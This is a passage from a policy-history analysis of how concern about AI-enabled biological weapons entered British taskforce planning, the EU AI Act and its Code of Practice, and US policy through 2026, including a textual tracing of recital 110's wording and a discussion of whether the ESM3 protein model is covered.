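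The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank funded by philanthropic donors, had sought several of these measures. In 2021 it had recommended that one body lead preparation for the full range of biological threats and that all DNA synthesis be screened. The lead minister and the new unit met the first recommendation, but the second remained only a possibility. In a joint response, CSER and CLTR welcomed the clearer leadership and the investment in disease surveillance, and urged the government to sustain its spending.

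It is hard to tell how much of this CLTR caused. After COVID-19, many people wanted clearer leadership on biological threats, and the government had already said in its 2021 review of security policy that it would revisit the 2018 strategy. Because CLTR was asking for what officials already intended, it would appear influential whether or not it was.

CLTR was unusual in covering both biosecurity and AI. Sophie Rose, its senior biosecurity adviser, told a committee of the UK Parliament that it was based in Whitehall and had separate teams for biosecurity, AI and risk management. In its response to the AI white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR praised ministers for recognising that foundation models might need different rules. In August, researchers from CLTR, CSER and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, produced *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*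 (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for British policymakers. CLTR had less success on legislation. In 2024 it warned the government of the risks of moving too slowly, but ministers still did not bring forward a law on the most powerful models.

### Who supplied the taskforce's expertise

When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. In a report on 7 September, the day it took its new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which had risen from three to more than 50 in eleven weeks. It gave no equivalent figure for biology. The new staff had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and a Berkeley research centre on safe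 AI.

The report explains its concern about biology in one sentence, stating that a system that becomes better at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". The sentence just before it makes a similar point about software and cybersecurity. The report does not mention the strategy that the Cabinet Office had published in June, even though the science department was responsible for the part on responsible innovation.

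The taskforce's advisory board had seven members:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security
- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning
- Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
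- Matt Clifford, the prime minister's joint representative for the summit, as vice-chair

Three of the board's seven members came from national security, but none came from Porton Down or the UK Health Security Agency. Stokes-Lampard joined to advise on uses of AI in everyday medicine. The board could get intelligence on biological weapons through Keast-Butler and Collins, but its makeup suggests that Hogarth saw the problem as one of AI and security and thought biologists could be hired on contract.

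Hogarth (2023) reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* on 30 October that the taskforce now had 11 partner organisations and researchers with a combined 150 years of experience. He had also recruited Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI.

| Partners | Field | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research | Catastrophic risks, especially loss of human control | Non-profits with grants from Open Philanthropy |
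| RAND | Policy research, including biosecurity | Mainly US government contracts; also grants from Open Philanthropy |
| Gryphon Scientific | Biosecurity | Commercial; clients included AI companies |
| Trail of Bits, Faculty, Advai | Cybersecurity and the testing of AI systems | Commercial |
| Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined | Social effects; tools for sharing access to models | Non-profits |

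At least five of the 11 partners had received money from Open Philanthropy, if ARC Evals is counted through its parent, the Alignment Research Center. But four of the five mainly studied loss of control. For biology the taskforce relied on RAND and Gryphon, two American organisations that had also worked on AI's biological risks in Washington. Its contacts at RAND were Jeff Alstott, who had testified to the Senate about AI and pandemics, and Christopher Mouton, who led the trial of chatbots in attack planning. The taskforce contracted Gryphon in October, along with Advai and Faculty. According to the announcement reposted in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), the three were to study, among other things, how AI can improve people's abilities in specialised fields, which is close to a definition of uplift.

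Officials in London and Washington got much of their technical advice on AI and biology from the same few people, so the two governments' later agreement about the danger did not rest on independent assessments.

### Critics' accounts and the official one

In September Politico Europe reported that people and organisations linked to effective altruism had helped turn Sunak's attention to extreme risks. The staff list and the partners give that report some support. Spiked went much further at the end of the year, claiming that politicians had unknowingly joined "a strange elite cult", but it offered no evidence about particular decisions.

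On the eve of the summit, the Guardian stressed how well an emphasis on apocalyptic dangers suited business. Rules against future catastrophes would cost companies little for the moment, while rules on copyright, bias or workplace surveillance would affect products they already sold. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the campaign group The Citizens, pointed to personal links as well, noting that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in 2017 in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford had co-founded. The investment shows that they knew each other, which is not surprising in the small world of London technology, but it doesn't show that Clifford took his view of the risks from them.

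Officials explained the change differently, saying that only the AI companies were testing their models and that governments needed a neutral body to do it. Hogarth's taskforce and Sunak both described the companies as "marking their own homework". In a speech on 26 October, Sunak also said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, but that he would not "rush to regulate" something the government did not yet understand.

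This reasoning is sensible and answers part of the Guardian's criticism, because a company that wanted only flattering publicity would not obviously welcome an outside tester. Sunak's refusal to legislate would also fit a desire to please business, but it is poor evidence either way, because his government had already opposed new AI laws in March, before it showed much interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

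Some critics also had business interests. Computer Weekly reported that panellists at a Royal Society event the day before Sunak's speech argued that talk of existential risk distracted from present harms. One of them was Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which published its models openly and had reason to fear rules aimed at dangerous capabilities.

### Why Britain turned to frontier AI

Company proximity best explains the timing of the turn. In April the taskforce existed mainly to build up British industry. In May Sunak met three chief executives who talked about existential risk and proposed a summit. By mid-June he had a summit, promises of access to their models and a taskforce devoted to safety. These events followed one another closely, but Sunak would also have invited the three men to Downing Street if he had already decided to make AI his cause. He was also about to visit Washington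 and would have wanted something to announce there. The meeting probably sped up the turn and shaped it, but was not its only cause.

Funded advocacy may have contributed to the turn, but the taskforce's partners can't have caused it, because they joined afterwards. Earlier work by CSER, CLTR and similar groups could have prepared officials to take the executives seriously, and the clause in the white paper suggests that it did. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May statement, but the statement was influential because the heads of the leading companies had signed it.

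The word "frontier" shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. It spread in policy circles after July 2023, when a group led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI published a proposal for regulating "frontier AI", and the British taskforce adopted it two months later. Funded advocacy predicts just this sort of borrowing from funded papers, and GovAI had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Yet the paper's authors included Leung, who was then at OpenAI, and other company staff, along with Jess Whittlestone of CLTR and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project. Leung and Siddarth both went on to work with the taskforce. (Anderljung is also a co-author of the history by Ritchie and colleagues, so that account comes from inside the same community.)

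Biodefence bodies and memories of COVID-19 did little to start Britain's change of course, but the pandemic did influence how the government carried it out. Ministers modelled the AI taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's vaccines. The AI taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in 2020 and came from the prime minister's private office. Hogarth reported to Sunak as well as to the science secretary. A few advisers could change policy within weeks in such a small system, which may be why Britain moved so fast with no new law and few staff.

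### Why biology ranked high

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official statement of the meeting's scope, lists two priorities, misuse and loss of control, and its first examples of misuse are biological and cyber attacks. Once Britain had decided to focus on frontier models, it could instead have concentrated on disinformation, fraud or unemployment. Officials acknowledged other harms, such as bias, misinformation and mass automation, but left them to existing forums, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process.

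Summit diplomacy also influenced how Britain ranked AI risks. A new international meeting needed a subject that other meetings did not already cover. Others already dealt with bias and privacy, but most had not addressed the risk that AI could help would-be bioterrorists. For a purely domestic policy, the same officials might have chosen a broader list of risks, as they had in March.

However, a gap in the diplomatic calendar does not by itself explain the focus on biology, and the details show the companies' influence. The White House commitments of July, made after consultations that included Britain, had already paired biosecurity with cybersecurity, and the taskforce used the same pair in September. In the new institute's first months, its testers asked whether models "meaningfully lower barriers" for attackers, much the same phrase as in the July text. The June strategy had instead discussed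 automated laboratories and DNA synthesis. If the biodefence staff had supplied the concern, these subjects would probably have reappeared in the taskforce's reports, but they don't.

The scope contains one sign of more specialised advice. Besides frontier models, it covers a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, which could include the biological design tools that the companies seldom mentioned.

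The institutional readiness explanation is more convincing if it includes the intelligence agencies. The government's security review had already judged it likely that a terrorist group would carry out a successful CBRN attack by 2030. Officials who accepted that forecast needed little persuading that a new source of technical help was worth examining. The GCHQ director and two senior security officials sat on the board, which would have kept such threats in view. But GCHQ specialises in cyber security, and biology never ranked clearly above it that autumn. The order of the two changed from document to document, which counts against explanations based on biodefence bodies or the pandemic.

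The early clause in the white paper is evidence for the influence of funded advocacy, or at least of the wider community of existential-risk researchers that philanthropists supported. It listed biology among the extreme risks before the companies' warnings could have had much effect. Those warnings then added the detail about chatbots and novices. On this reading, both influences mattered at different stages, though the evidence for the earlier one is a single clause by an unknown author.

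### Did the summit cause the concern?

For Britain, the Declaration mostly recorded a concern the government already had. The taskforce had named biosecurity eight weeks earlier, and British officials wrote the agenda. Ministers and senior officials met counterparts from more than 30 countries beforehand. In October, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". The final Declaration includes the word "catastrophic", along with the scope's two main categories, deliberate misuse and problems of control.

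Britain accepted a broader text than its own plan for the meeting, which suggests that the other governments changed some things. The Declaration mentions human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and it puts disinformation in the same sentence as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Biology remained in the text throughout. China also signed, and promising to worry about biological misuse required no concession from Beijing because the treaty banning biological weapons already binds it.

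Hosting the summit still affected British policy by giving officials a deadline. The taskforce recruited researchers and signed up partners to have demonstrations ready for the first day. The government also released a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI, which drew on previously classified information. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, later credited this work with persuading nine companies to let governments test their next models and Sunak to make the taskforce permanent. The dates only partly support this, because Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 26 October, six days before the demonstrations. He may have seen drafts of the research, but it is at least as likely that he wanted an achievement to present to his guests.

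The concern also continued after the event. By February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before their release, and its work on misuse had two parts, one on chemical and biological capabilities and the other on cyber attacks. It had inherited the taskforce's £100 million, far more than its American and European equivalents received. But companies gave it access to unreleased models voluntarily, and no British law required them to continue.

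## How biological risk entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. According to Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the Commission wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights where existing law did not, and it feared that member states would split the single market by passing conflicting rules. The proposal banned some uses of AI and set conditions for others, but it contained no rules for general-purpose models, so it did not clearly cover a chatbot that could explain virology.

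The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It added an article on general-purpose systems that other companies might build into high-risk products. The European Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, adding duties for the developers of foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reports that Parliament defined these models partly by their training on "broad data at scale".

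Spain held the Council's presidency that autumn and had to merge the two approaches. In the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note to national ambassadors dated 28 November, the presidency explained that both institutions wanted to divide responsibility more fairly along the supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the one that sells a product built on it. There is no mention of biological weapons in that explanation or in the merged rules on these models. If the Council or the Parliament had asked for a passage on them, the note would probably have mentioned it. The absence isn't conclusive, because the negotiators had not yet written most of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law.

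### Eight days in late 2023

Nearly all of what became recital 110, including the item on CBRN risks, was in the draft by 6 December, when the final talks between the three institutions began. The text appears in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which marks its changes against an earlier "Commission compromise proposal", so Commission officials probably added it.

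A second addition came in the same eight days. The Commission may designate a model as posing "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, and an annex lists what it should consider when deciding. On 28 November, the annex listed the model's size, training data, cost and test scores. By 6 December, it also listed the type of input a model takes, with "biological sequences" as the example.

Biological risk got little attention in Brussels in early December 2023. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the presidency's plan for foundation models. They preferred codes of conduct to binding rules. Negotiators also had to settle when the police could use facial recognition. By 7 December, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), they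 had a provisional deal on the models, under which stricter duties would apply automatically above 10²⁵ training operations. The Council had wanted 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's October 2023 executive order.

The Act became law in June 2024, more than seven months after the American order and the Bletchley Declaration, but its passage on biological weapons was already in the draft 37 days after Biden signed the order. Most of the European delay was therefore the time the EU takes to finish a law.

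### The missing comma

On 30 October 2023, the same day as the American order, the G7 published a voluntary code for AI developers. The G7 is a group of seven large democracies, and the EU also takes part in its meetings. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) puts CBRN risks first in a list of seven, in an item that ends with "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", which is missing a comma after "design". The same phrase, also without the comma, appears in the EU draft of 6 December and in the official text of the law, in the European Commission's *Recital 110*.

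The earliest known version of the phrase appears in the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, and it includes the comma.

| Date | Text | Wording on weapons | Wording on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | US company commitments | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "give significant attention" |
| September 2023 | Second round of US commitments | Same as July | "give significant attention" |
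| 30 October 2023 | G7 code | "development, design acquisition, or use" | "devote attention" |
| 28 November 2023 | Council presidency's draft | No such passage | None |
| 6 December 2023 | Compromise draft | Same as the G7 code | "devote attention" |
| 26 January 2024 | Agreed text | Same as the G7 code | "devote attention" |
| 13 June 2024 | AI Act, recital 110 | Same as the G7 code | "pay attention" |

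The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) still had the comma, so someone dropped it in the following weeks, while the G7 governments were finishing their code. The American list could have reached those governments directly. In July the White House had said it wanted the commitments to support Japan's leadership of the G7 talks, and it had consulted France, Germany and Italy, which belong to both the G7 and the EU.

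A likelihood ratio can measure how strongly the missing comma suggests copying. The figures here are illustrative. If the EU's drafters had never seen the G7 code or the American list, they might choose the same four nouns in the same order 1 time in 100, and then omit the same comma 1 time in 50, making the chance of a match 1 in 5,000. If they copied the phrase from the code, the mistake would survive unless somebody corrected it, so the chance of a match might be 80%.

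likelihood ratio = P(match if copied) ÷ P(match if written independently) = 0.8 ÷ 0.0002 = 4,000

Someone who began with only a 10% suspicion of copying, or odds of 1 to 9, would end with odds of 4,000 to 9, or about 99.8%. Even if the four nouns were ten times likelier to match by chance, the ratio would still be 400 and the answer about 98%. Biden's order described the same danger on the same day as the G7 code but used the words "design, synthesize, acquire, or use", so people who describe this danger independently don't necessarily choose the same words.

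The drafters might instead have copied the American list directly. The nouns would then match anyway, and only the comma would need an accident, at 1 in 50. The ratio in favour of the G7 code falls to 0.8 ÷ 0.02, or 40, which is still strong. Other details point the same way. The recital and the code both mention models that train other models, interference with critical infrastructure, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire domain activity". None of these is in the July list. (The last phrase is odd English and may be a literal translation of the French *domaine d'activité*, so the code was probably not a purely American text.)

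The copying also left awkward grammar in the recital. The G7 governments had written of lower barriers to entry "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The EU's drafters removed the non-state actors but kept "including for", whose purpose is now unclear. In the item on hacking, they made an active sentence passive and dropped "which", leaving the phrase "the ways in vulnerability discovery" in the law. The 6 December draft has "international approaches such have so far identified", perhaps because someone deleted the name of a document after "such as". The final recital still attributes the list to "international approaches".

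One of those approaches was the Bletchley Declaration. The recital's item on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" repeats the Declaration's wording and is not in the G7 code. The European case therefore provides nearly conclusive evidence for the summit diplomacy explanation, since the drafters took their sentence from the Declaration and the G7 code, which were both about five weeks old.

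This evidence shows how the wording reached the Act, but very little about how much EU officials worried about biological weapons. A drafter with days to finish a long law has good reason to copy a list that France, Germany and Italy have already approved, whatever the drafter thinks of each item. Commission officials also took part in the G7 talks and may have helped write the code, so the evidence does not show that the EU merely received the wording. The July list followed OpenAI's account of GPT-4, so a company's description of its own product passed through Washington and the G7 into European law in nine months. This did not require close ties between Brussels and the company.

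The annex's example of biological sequences does not appear in the G7 code, but the American order set a lower reporting limit for models trained mainly on such data. This overlap and the Council's 10²⁶ figure are both signs that somebody in the negotiations had read the order. Someone with specialist knowledge may also have suggested the example. In October 2023 Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose of CLTR, the British think tank, had warned against rules that covered too narrow a range of models, but no public record connects them with the annex.

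### A small place in a long law

Officials do not seem to have cared much about the passage at first. The presidency explained the final deal to ambassadors in the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). Its summary has ten pages and fourteen headings, including biometric surveillance, copyright and fines, but does not mention biological weapons. The recital itself lists CBRN as one of eight items, alongside bias and disinformation.

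The recital creates no duty of its own, but it still has some legal effect. The Act's articles require developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They define systemic risk broadly, by its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would find it hard to argue that it had assessed the risks the legislators had in mind. Neither the July commitments nor the Bletchley Declaration gave any government comparable legal leverage over developers.

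The duties arrived slowly. They applied from August 2025, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and they published the final version in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category covers accidents as well as attacks. Bias and disinformation are not among the four, although the recital gives them as much space as CBRN. Between 2023 and 2025, biological risk went from one item in a borrowed list of eight to part of one of the four risks that signatories must assess.

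The people who led the drafting help to explain this. Yoshua Bengio, who had advised the British taskforce, chaired one of the working groups. One of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the only frontier AI researcher in Britain's science department. Another group had two vice-chairs with different views of the evidence: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who had helped to popularise the term "frontier AI", and Anka Reuel, a co-author of the paper by Peppin and colleagues that found the concern about biology overstated. The Commission drew on much the same network as the British government had. Its members did not all agree, and companies, academics and campaigners commented on every draft, but after 2023 the concern reached Brussels through personal ties as well as documents.

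The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has legal powers but limited means of testing. In November 2023 the presidency had described it as the first body in the world able to enforce rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers and evaluate their models. But it has no equivalent of Porton Down, and in 2025 it put out a tender worth about €9 million for outside help with testing on several subjects, including CBRN. The EU thus sought scientific help after passing its law, whereas Britain funded scientists who depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Britain had given its taskforce £100 million in 2023, though the two sums aren't strictly comparable because the British figure is a whole budget and the EU figure covers only a set of contracts.

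The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It added a prohibition, unrelated to biology, on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse.

### Are biological design tools covered?

The EU's treatment of biological design tools, specialist software that companies' warnings seldom mentioned, is the clearest test of how seriously it took biology in particular. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one such tool, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. The model comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the other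 two are available only through the company's own service, which filters requests.

To fall under the stricter duties, ESM3 must first count as a general-purpose model and then as one with systemic risk.

| Legal criterion | Source | How ESM3 fares |
|---|---|---|
| "Significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks | Article 3 | Unclear: many tasks, all about proteins |
| At least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data | Recital 98 | Meets it |
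| More than 10²³ training operations | Commission guidelines, 2025 | Depends on the version |
| Able to generate language, or images or video from text | Commission guidelines, 2025 | Fails, if "language" means human language |
| More than 10²⁵ training operations, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | Article 51 | Fails |
| Designation by the Commission, considering inputs such as biological sequences | Article 51 and Annex XIII | Possible, but only for a general-purpose model |

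In practice, the Commission's guidelines determine which models the rules cover. They give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is excluded, and the Commission reasons that no other skill gives a model as wide a range of abilities as language does. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. They regard this as a mistake, and see the words "biological sequences" in the annex as a sign that the legislators had biological risk in mind.

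That is a fair reading of the annex, but the clause also makes sense as a way to catch general models that accept DNA or protein sequences, which would be more worrying than general models that do not. The legislators may never have considered a tool that only does biology.

Qureshi and colleagues also appear to overstate the computing power used to train the smallest version of ESM3. They report about 10²⁴ operations on 771 billion tokens, or units of data. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ for this 1.4-billion-parameter model, well below the guidelines' threshold of 10²³. The larger figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the version that anyone can download meets neither the computing power criterion nor the language criterion, and changing the language rule would bring in only versions that the company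 already controls.

How much the gap matters depends on how dangerous such tools are, and specialists disagree about that. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, a judgement they call subjective. Peppin and colleagues thought such tools were unlikely to add much to the real risk. The Commission could still change its position, because the guidelines are not binding, each case needs its own assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

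The American order had dealt with the same problem by setting a separate limit for biological models. The largest ESM3 model exceeds that limit about tenfold, though the order is no longer in force. If biodefence specialists had shaped the European rules, they would probably have included a similar limit. The rules seem to have been designed for chatbots, with biology added to the list of risks that chatbots might pose.

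### DNA orders and the Biotech Act

The EU took up gene synthesis screening separately and later. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a European Biotech Act, meant mainly to help the health biotechnology industry compete. The proposal would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, to check orders and customers. It needed approval from the Parliament and the member states to become law.

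The Commission made this proposal a little over two years after Biden's order. The American condition bound only researchers with federal grants, while the European duty would fall on sellers, whoever the customer was. Officials in both places applied an existing remedy through the system they already had, which was research funding in Washington and market regulation in Brussels. The screening rules are not necessarily connected with AI, so they are better evidence of concern about biosecurity in general than about chatbots.

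### Advocates and companies in Brussels

Philanthropists paid for advocacy on the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, had argued since 2021 that the law should cover general-purpose systems, and it kept staff in Brussels to lobby for this. Its largest gift came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, not from Open Philanthropy. The Future Society, another non-profit, worked on the same part of the law. Both groups focused mainly on general-purpose AI as a whole, and there is no sign of a campaign on biological weapons as large as RAND's work in Washington. Most of the specialist literature on biological tools and the Act dates from 2025 and 2026, after the Act became law.

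This kind of advocacy could still have mattered indirectly, by encouraging the EU to write rules on general-purpose models. Without those rules, recital 110 would have had no place in the Act. But ChatGPT was a much more visible reason to write them, and Smuha identifies it as the reason the EU did.

Companies also had plenty of contact with EU institutions, mostly to argue for a lighter law. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials the year before against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk. The French developer Mistral opposed strict rules for foundation models, and the French government took up its argument. None of this was comparable to the private briefings on biology that Anthropic gave American officials. Records of Brussels lobbying usually list who met but give little detail about what they discussed, so similar briefings could have happened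 unnoticed. Any such briefings were probably not important, since Commission officials borrowed their description of the danger from the G7.

### Why the concern came later and as law

One possible explanation of the European pattern is that the EU had no leading AI company. The US government could summon the heads of the main developers and obtain promises from them, and Sunak could get early access to their models by asking. The EU had less to offer these companies and a greater need to compel them. This explanation fits the EU's weak testing capacity and its reliance on legal duties. It fits the dates less well, because the Commission chose to legislate in 2021, when no government had voluntary agreements of this kind with the companies. A further complication is that closeness to companies can lower a risk on the agenda as well as raise it. The French government was close to Mistral,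 whose staff later helped to write a sceptical paper about biological risk, and it resisted the rules that would carry the concern into law.

The EU's limited security powers explain the form better. The Act excludes national security from its scope, and the drafting history shows the effect of that limit. The presidency's text of 28 November included risks to "national security" in the definition of systemic risk. By 6 December, "public security", a term used routinely in EU market law, had replaced it. The EU cannot run an intelligence service or a weapons laboratory, but it can tell companies what to do before they sell a product, so it took that approach to biological weapons. The same recital treats hacking the same way, which suggests that the form came from the EU's powers and had little to do with anything specific to biology.

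Institutional readiness therefore accounts for the form that biological risk took in the EU if it includes the readiness of market regulators, but does poorly if it covers only biodefence bodies. HERA, the health emergency authority, had CBRN threats among its priorities and was responsible for buying medical stockpiles, yet the Act gives it no role, and nothing in the recital's wording suggests that its staff helped write it.

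The AI Act also shows little sign of Europe's experience of COVID-19. The recital is about weapons, and laboratory accidents appear only later, in the Code of Practice. The pandemic is more likely to have influenced the Biotech Act, since the Commission's health department led the work on it, but that act's remedy is to check who is buying DNA. American officials had recommended such checks since 2010, and they have little to do with the vaccine shortages that shaped European health policy after 2020.

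## Washington after the change of government in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a short replacement, Executive Order 14179, which called for American dominance in AI and did not mention biology. Critics of the old order now had power, including Ted Cruz, who had demanded that RAND explain its part in drafting it and who became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee.

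If a network of funded experts was all that kept AI biological risk on the agenda, the risk should have dropped off it when the government changed in 2025. This is only a partial test, because the change removed only some of the network's support. The new administration revoked an order and removed many sympathetic officials, but private donors still had their money, think tanks stayed open, and AI companies went on testing their models.

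### A gain-of-function order with a clause on DNA sales

The first sign of continuity was Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which Trump signed on 5 May 2025. It directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and to suspend such research at home until a new policy was ready. The Biden administration's 2024 policy on gain-of-function research was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

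In the order, Trump accuses the Biden administration of "recklessness" and cites COVID-19 as proof that gain-of-function research is dangerous. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* disputes that reasoning. The order does not mention AI.

Even so, Trump's order kept the main biological remedy of 2023, gene synthesis screening. The White House science office had 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework, and researchers with federal grants would still have to buy from sellers that followed it. Under new penalties, a researcher who broke the rules could lose current funding and up to five years of future grants, and the breach could count against the whole institution. Trump also asked for a strategy, within 180 days, to extend screening to work done without federal money, which Biden's order had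 not attempted.

Screening is an old remedy that doesn't depend on any one justification. Officials recommended it in 2010 because of terrorism and in 2023 because of AI, and in 2025 it was tied to a dispute about laboratories. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and to software that private groups wrote for DNA sellers a few years later.

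### The AI Action Plan and the renamed testing body

The White House published its main AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The plan is mostly about building data centres, removing regulation and beating China, but it closes with a section called "Invest in Biosecurity". It warns that AI could create new ways for "malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The plan's first demand, according to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, is that every institution with federal research funding should use DNA sellers that screen both orders and customers, and that the government should enforce this. The plan also proposed that sellers share information about suspicious customers.

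The preceding section recommends that the government test frontier models for cyber risks and for whether they could help people develop CBRN or explosive weapons. That job went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Until June 2025, CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in November 2023. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But under the same announcement, CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

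The Action Plan kept both biology and cybersecurity but dropped several other risks from the 2023 list. It told NIST to take misinformation and diversity out of its guidance on AI risk.

| Biological provision in 2023 | What the new administration did in 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of very large models report their tests to Commerce | Dropped it | No federal duty |
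| A lower reporting limit for models trained on biological sequences | Dropped it | No federal duty |
| NIST writes benchmarks for biosecurity and cybersecurity | Gave CAISI the job of testing models for both | CAISI relies on companies' cooperation |
| Energy builds tools to test for nuclear, biological and chemical threats | Asked agencies with weapons expertise to help CAISI | As above |
| Studies by Homeland Security and the National Academies | Ordered no successors | Both bodies have published |
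| A framework for gene synthesis screening | Ordered a replacement within 90 days | Replacement came out on 5 November 2026 |
| Grant recipients buy only from sellers who screen | Kept it and added penalties | Full force in October 2027 |
| Nothing on gain-of-function research | Suspended federal funding | Funding ban published in July 2026 |

The two measures that were dropped outright were both reporting rules based on computing power, the part of the 2023 order in which RAND's influence was clearest. Most of the measures that remained had grown out of older policies or were based in an agency. This pattern is consistent with institutional readiness and suggests that the network's most distinctive contribution was also its most fragile. A simpler explanation is that the reporting rules put duties on AI companies, and an administration opposed to AI regulation would probably have dropped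 them whoever had written them.

### Missed deadlines and missing staff

A plan is not the same as delivery, and on delivery the record is much weaker.

The replacement screening framework was due in early August 2025 and arrived 15 months late. The gain-of-function policy was due in early September 2025, and the government released it almost 11 months late. The strategy for research without federal money was due at the start of November 2025, but in July 2026 the government was still assigning the question to a working group.

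The delay mattered most for screening, because the May order had left the existing framework in doubt. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department page, told researchers that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that an update would follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken sellers' incentive to invest in screening. For that reason, ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked Congress to write the screening requirement into law.

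Many of the people who might have met the deadlines had gone. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* relays a Washington Post investigation of August 2026, based on accounts from three former officials. About 30 people had worked on biological security at the White House by the end of Biden's term. The new administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration also closed the pandemic preparedness office that Congress had created and a health security unit in the National Security Council, and it broke up parts of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

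Trump had said during the campaign that he would probably disband the pandemic office (Axios, *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup*, 2024). The administration reopened the office in the spring of 2026, after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The White House told the Washington Post that its commitment was "clear and ongoing" and that it had been strengthening a limited Biden-era policy, but it did not answer questions about staff. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* partly defends the changes, saying that every administration reorganises this work and that moving pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council put it beside the rest of biodefence. But it also concludes that the cuts left too few officials, and notes that nobody had updated the 2022 biodefence strategy. Although reorganisation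 can explain a closed office, it can't easily explain why a 90-day task took eighteen months.

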